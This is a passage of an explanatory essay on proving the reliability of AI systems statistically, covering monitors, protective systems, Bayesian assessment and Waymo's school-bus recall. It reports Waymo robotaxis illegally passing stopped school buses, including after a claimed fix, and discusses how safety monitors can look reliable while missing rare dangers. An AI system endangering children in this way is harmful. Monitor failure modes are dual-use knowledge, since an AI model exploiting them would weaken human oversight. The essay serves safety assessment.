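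Redundancy doesn't avoid this problem. Butler and Finelli give the example of three versions of a program that vote once a second, each of which fails on 1 run in a million. The system has about a 1 in 100 million chance of failing in any hour if the versions fail independently, but the chance could be as high as 1 in 100 if they don't. To rule that out by testing, engineers would have to show that no two versions fail together more often than the whole system is allowed to fail, which takes as long as testing the whole system.

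### What being safer on average leaves open

Testing can prove that a new model is safer on average long before it can prove anything about the model's rarest failures. In this invented example, a company compares two models for driving cars.

| Per million trips | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Minor accidents | 100 | 10 |
| Catastrophic accidents | 0 | 0.1 |
| Total harm, if a catastrophe equals 1,000 minor accidents | 100 | 110 |

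The new model does slightly more harm overall, but a trial of a million trips probably wouldn't reveal this. The trial would clearly show about 90% fewer accidents, and it would have a 90% chance of containing no catastrophe. With no catastrophes in a million trips, the 3/n rule only limits their rate to 3 per million, which is 30 times the true rate. At that limit, the new model would be about 30 times as harmful as the old one.

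Engineers often use minor accidents and near misses to estimate how often serious accidents will happen. This works when both have the same causes, as when a driver who often brakes late eventually crashes. The method is much less useful for Model B, because the model's worst failure may have nothing in common with the minor ones in the record.

### How a protective system changes the burden

Engineers can avoid much of this testing if they put a simple protective system around the model and test that system separately. Suppose the protective system may fail at most once in 10,000 demands (occasions when it has to act). By the 3/n rule, it must handle about 30,000 demands in a row without failing to demonstrate that it meets this limit. The UK's nuclear regulator accepts no stronger claim than one failure in 10,000 demands for a single computer-based system, but a protective system so simple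 that it may have no faults could justify a stronger one.

If the model calls on the protective system once every 1,000 hours, the two together will fail dangerously about once every 10 million hours. Proving that directly would take 30 million hours without a dangerous failure, or more than 3,400 years with one system. Testing the parts separately is far quicker. If each simulated demand takes a minute, 30,000 of them take three weeks, and running ten models for six weeks would give a fair idea of how often demands arise.

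The same approach works for Model B, whose safeguards needed to miss fewer than 1 failure in 100. To show this, the safeguards must stop about 300 failures in a row. Model B fails on only 1 task in 1,000, so waiting for 300 failures to occur naturally would take about 300,000 tasks, as many as testing the whole system for harm. Testing the safeguards separately saves time only if engineers can produce the failures themselves.

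This is where unpredictable failures cause trouble, because the test demands must resemble the real ones. The model's own failures create many of the demands. If nobody knows what those failures will look like, nobody can be sure of having tested the right demands. Let u be the share of real demands that belong to kinds missing from the test. Then

chance of failure on demand = (1 − u) × failure rate on tested kinds + u × failure rate on new kinds

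If a protective system handles 30,000 test demands without a failure, it probably fails on fewer than 1 in 10,000 demands of the kinds tested. But if 1% of real demands are of new kinds, and the system fails on a tenth of those, it fails on about 1 in 900 demands overall. A million more tests of the familiar kinds would hardly change that figure.

Engineers can estimate u from operating records with a method that Alan Turing and the statistician I. J. Good devised. The chance that the next demand will be of a new kind is roughly the share of recorded demands whose kind has appeared exactly once. If 20 of 1,000 recorded demands were each the only one of their kind, about 2% of future demands will be of new kinds. The estimate depends on how finely engineers divide demands into kinds, and it does not measure how well the protective system will handle the new ones.

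A safeguard that responds to a physical hazard is easier to test fairly. Engineers testing an emergency brake can choose speeds, distances and road surfaces from the whole range in which it might have to act, including combinations that no model has produced yet. To estimate an overall failure rate, they also need to know how often each combination arises, which changes with the model, as it did in Terrosi and colleagues' driving simulations. Engineers testing a monitor that judges advice or software have no comparable range of conditions to sample from.

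### Adding what engineers already know

The 3/n rule uses only the test results, but engineers usually have other relevant knowledge, such as how carefully the developers worked and how similar systems have performed. Bayesian inference combines this knowledge with the data, but it normally requires a complete prior (a probability for every possible failure rate), which hardly anyone can justify.

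*The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) describes conservative Bayesian inference, which requires the assessor to state only the beliefs that the evidence supports. Many priors will fit those beliefs, and the method finds the one that gives the least confidence in the claim after accounting for the data.

For example, an assessor may be 90% confident before the test that a protective system meets its design target of 1 failure in 100,000 demands, and want to claim that it fails on no more than 1 in 10,000. The most sceptical prior that fits this belief puts a 90% probability on a rate exactly at the target and the other 10% on a rate just worse than the claim. After n clean demands,

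confidence in the claim = a(1 − t)ⁿ / [a(1 − t)ⁿ + (1 − a)(1 − b)ⁿ]

where a is the starting confidence, t is the target rate and b is the rate in the claim. The clean record counts in favour of the claim because it is more likely under t than under b. With these numbers, confidence reaches 95% after about 8,300 clean demands, compared with 30,000 under the 3/n rule. An assessor who started only 50% confident would need about 32,700.

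The conclusion therefore depends heavily on the starting belief. For a small program that specialists have checked line by line, 90% may be reasonable. It is much harder to justify for a neural network whose failures nobody can explain, and an assessor who chooses 90% anyway has mostly assumed the conclusion.

Salako and Muhammad found that poor records of past failures can also make an assessor overconfident. In their example, a self-driving car's monitor either allows a manoeuvre or intervenes, so it can raise a false alarm or miss a danger. The assessor starts 90% confident that the monitor meets a target of about one error in 9 billion decisions and requires 95% confidence in the final claim. The monitor makes one error after about 900 billion error-free decisions. If the assessor knows which kind of error it was, restoring 95% confidence takes about 10 trillion more error-free decisions.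 If the log records only "one failure", the same method requires about a thousandth as many.

A monitor could meet its overall target while almost never missing a danger, if nearly all its errors were false alarms. If the assessor thinks this may be such a monitor, a single miss is strong evidence that something is wrong. A log that doesn't separate misses from false alarms doesn't show whether such a miss occurred, so an estimate that is conservative given the log can still be dangerously optimistic about the monitor. If the assessor can't rule out that a good monitor would practically never make one kind of error, no amount of error-free operation restores confidence.

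These error rates are far beyond what anyone could test, and Salako and Muhammad present them only as illustrations. But developers can easily act on the finding by recording what kind of failure occurred and in which conditions. If older logs lack this detail, they can repeat the calculation for every possible mix of failures and use the lowest resulting confidence. This problem did not arise in records without failures.

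A clean record can mislead if its trials were not independent. When Salako and Muhammad allowed for some doubt about independence, confidence first rose as clean trials accumulated and then fell, eventually towards zero. Confidence can fall because a very long run without failures may mean that conditions stayed easy throughout. A car driven only in dry weather, for example, can build up a long clean record that gives no evidence of how it handles rain.

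### Waymo's crash record

Waymo's robotaxis have driven far enough to give good evidence about fairly common accidents. A spokesperson told The Independent that the cars have 12 times fewer crashes that injure pedestrians than human benchmarks. Waymo divides the number of crashes by the miles its cars drive without anyone at the wheel, then compares that rate with an estimate for human drivers on similar roads. The human rate is harder to estimate because crash rates differ between cities and types of road, and drivers don't report every minor crash to the police.

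*What experts say about LA's autonomous cars and their safety record* (Perez, 2026) reports that Waymo's record is improving but comes with caveats. One reason for caution is that Waymo itself produces the comparison with human drivers. Still, according to NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, Waymo's cars had passed 100 million miles by July 2025 and were adding about 2 million a week. Over that distance, a twelvefold difference in injuries is much too large to be luck, and moderate errors in the estimate for human drivers would not remove it.

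The record is much weaker evidence about deaths. Drivers with the average US fatality rate would have a 34% chance of covering 100 million miles without a death. At 2 million miles a week, Waymo would reach RAND's 275 million miles in early 2027, and it should get there sooner because its fleet is growing. A single death before then, whoever caused it, would raise the distance needed to about 435 million miles.

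The crash record also omits dangerous behaviour that has not yet led to a crash, such as Waymo's cars passing stopped school buses while children got on and off.

### The school-bus recall

US drivers generally have to stop for a school bus while its red lights are flashing or its stop arm is out. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo filed with NHTSA, explains why Waymo's cars sometimes stopped and then drove on too early. The software already had a feature to keep the cars from blocking priority vehicles such as buses. A release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. With the new predictions, the software could treat a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus, and the car would then drive off to clear the path.

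Waymo noticed the first known case on 22 September, soon after deploying the release widely. Its engineers identified the behaviour in October, and the company installed a correction on all affected cars between 5 and 17 November. Waymo knew of 12 citations between 25 September and 14 November, and no collisions. At 2 million miles a week, that is about one citation per 1.2 million miles, too rare to find in a short road test.

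On 5 November, Waymo wrote to the school district in Austin, Texas, that updates were in place to resolve the issue. In a later reply, which NHTSA published, the district counted 19 violations since the start of the school year, five of them after Waymo's letter. In one, a car drove past the bus just after a student had crossed in front of it, while the student was still in the road. Some of the five cars may not have had the update yet, because Waymo did not finish installing it until 17 November.

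Waymo announced a recall of 3,067 vehicles in December. According to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025), the company said it believed the corrections it had already made were sufficient and that it would not suspend service near schools, although the Texas authorities had asked it to. The violations continued, and School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* reports that the Austin district had counted 24 by mid-January 2026.

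On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query covering 2,895 vehicles to investigate whether the recall had solved the problem. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents the regulator had identified happened after Waymo said the correction was fully in place. NHTSA will assess whether the correction was adequate and what caused the later incidents, and opening the query was not a finding that the correction failed.

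Waymo replied that it had significantly improved how its cars behave around school buses. It also said it had received no school-bus citations since March (St-Pierre, 2026, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*).

In an earlier response, Waymo pointed to its low rate of pedestrian injuries. Koopman, in *The Waymo School Bus Problem*, objects that the company was using its overall record to defend a particular danger, which it had tried and failed to correct at least twice. The overall record doesn't answer his concern, because Waymo's cars can be much safer than human drivers on average and still have a specific fault that puts children at risk. That fault would not necessarily make them worse than human drivers around school buses, since people often pass the buses too. In one Austin incident in January 2026, five other vehicles passed the same bus as the Waymo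 car.

### Why the repair was hard to verify

That January incident shows why removing one cause may not remove the hazard. According to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the Waymo car stopped and sent a remote assistant a query about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant wrongly answered "No", and the car drove on. The recall addressed cases where the software determined that the car was blocking the bus, so the correction could have worked as Waymo intended and still not prevented this violation.

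Waymo at least knew which decision had gone wrong in the original cases. When engineers understand a cause that well, they can recreate the conditions and check that the failure no longer happens. In ordinary software, they can often also read the code to find the other situations the fault affects. With a learned system, they can replay the failed encounters, but success on those does not show how the system will respond to a bus with unusual lights or one on a wider road. Retraining might even teach the system to handle little beyond the recorded cases.

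If engineers don't understand what caused a failure, they have to test a repair by waiting to see whether the failure returns. If it used to happen on 1 task in a million, they need 3 million tasks without it to show with 95% confidence that the repair has lowered the rate at all, and 30 million to show that it has cut the rate to a tenth. With fewer than 3 million, the failure may be absent by chance even if the repair did nothing.

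The Austin figures show how uncertain such comparisons are. The district recorded an average of 1.5 violations a week up to late November, then five more by mid-January, a period of roughly five school weeks after allowing for holidays. At the old rate, we would expect seven or eight violations in that time, with about a 24% chance of five or fewer. The figures are therefore consistent with either a modest improvement or none.

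The regulator's statement that most incidents came after the correction is also weak evidence that the correction failed to reduce the incident rate. The faulty release was in wide use for about two months before the correction was complete, while the period afterwards lasted nearly a year. If there were 20 incidents in the first 8 school weeks and 21 in the next 35, most would have come after the correction even though the weekly rate had fallen by about three quarters. NHTSA has not published the counts needed to compare the rates. Its statement does show that the correction did not eliminate the hazard.

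Waymo's reply is stronger evidence, but it concerns how its cars handle school buses now. Roughly 20 school weeks passed between the end of March and the start of the query. If every violation led to a citation, the 3/n rule would put the current rate below 0.15 a week, a tenth of the earlier rate in Austin alone. But many violations don't lead to a citation. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) notes that the regulator's summary lists eight citations from the Austin district, which had documented 19 violations. The improvement since March may also come from later software changes, so it doesn't show that the November 2025 correction was adequate.

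Camera footage from school buses would be better evidence than citations. If the school districts recorded every encounter between a Waymo car and a stopped bus, NHTSA could calculate the share in which the car failed to wait. Without the number of encounters, nobody can tell whether a month with few citations reflects better software or fewer Waymo cars near schools.

Some statistical models are meant to shorten the wait by predicting a program's reliability from how quickly it improved during earlier repairs. Butler and Finelli tested this idea on data from an experiment in which one program's failure rate fell from 98% of inputs to 0.08% over five repairs. If that trend continued, the program would need 17 repairs to reach the standard for aircraft. Finding the last fault alone would take about 22 billion test cases, or 42 years at 1,000 times the program's normal speed. The prediction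 also assumes that each repair removes a fault without adding another.

### How updates weaken earlier evidence

Waymo's cars completed their first 100 million miles before the August 2025 release, so those miles could not provide any evidence about a fault that the release introduced. The earlier software also made the cars move out of the way of buses, but this feature caused the fault only in combination with the new predictions. A review of only the part Waymo had changed might well have missed the fault.

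A single version of the software rarely stays in use long enough to build its own record. The faulty release was in use for about seven weeks, from its wide deployment in mid-September until the correction began on 5 November. At 2 million miles a week, the fleet drove about 14 million miles in that time, roughly a twentieth of RAND's 275 million. Even with no fatal crashes, that distance would have shown only that the release caused fewer than about one fatal crash per 5 million miles, while US drivers average one death per 92 million miles or so.

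Earlier evidence still has some value after an update, since most of the software usually stays the same. How much depends on how confident engineers are that the update has not made anything worse. If each update has a 1% chance of introducing a serious fault, the chance that at least one of 20 updates does so is 18%. Salako and Muhammad limit their results to the periods between significant updates or changes in operating conditions. They also describe extensions that let an assessor carry over some confidence from an earlier version if there are grounds for believing that the new one is at least as good. Those grounds are weak when developers can't predict how a change in one part will affect the rest.

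Developers can respond by releasing each update gradually, as Waymo did with its correction, and expanding only as far as the new version's record supports. Salako and Muhammad mention a formal version of this approach, which uses past safe operation to support a claim about a limited period ahead. The 3/n rule roughly illustrates it. After 1 million clean miles, the chance of a failure in the next 10,000 miles is at most about 3%, while over the next million it could be as high as 95%. A short extension is therefore easy to justify, and each one adds evidence for the next, although the early cars operate at some risk before there is much evidence.

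As with runtime assurance, engineers can keep more of their evidence if they leave a separate protective system unchanged when they update the model. The 30,000 demands that system has handled without failure still count, as long as the new model doesn't call on it in different situations. For a robotaxi near a school, a separate rule could keep the car stationary whenever it detects a stop arm, whatever the planning software predicts about the bus. That rule would have prevented the original violations from the August release wherever the car could see the stop arm. It would not have helped in January if the car relied on a remote assistant to tell it whether the signals were active.
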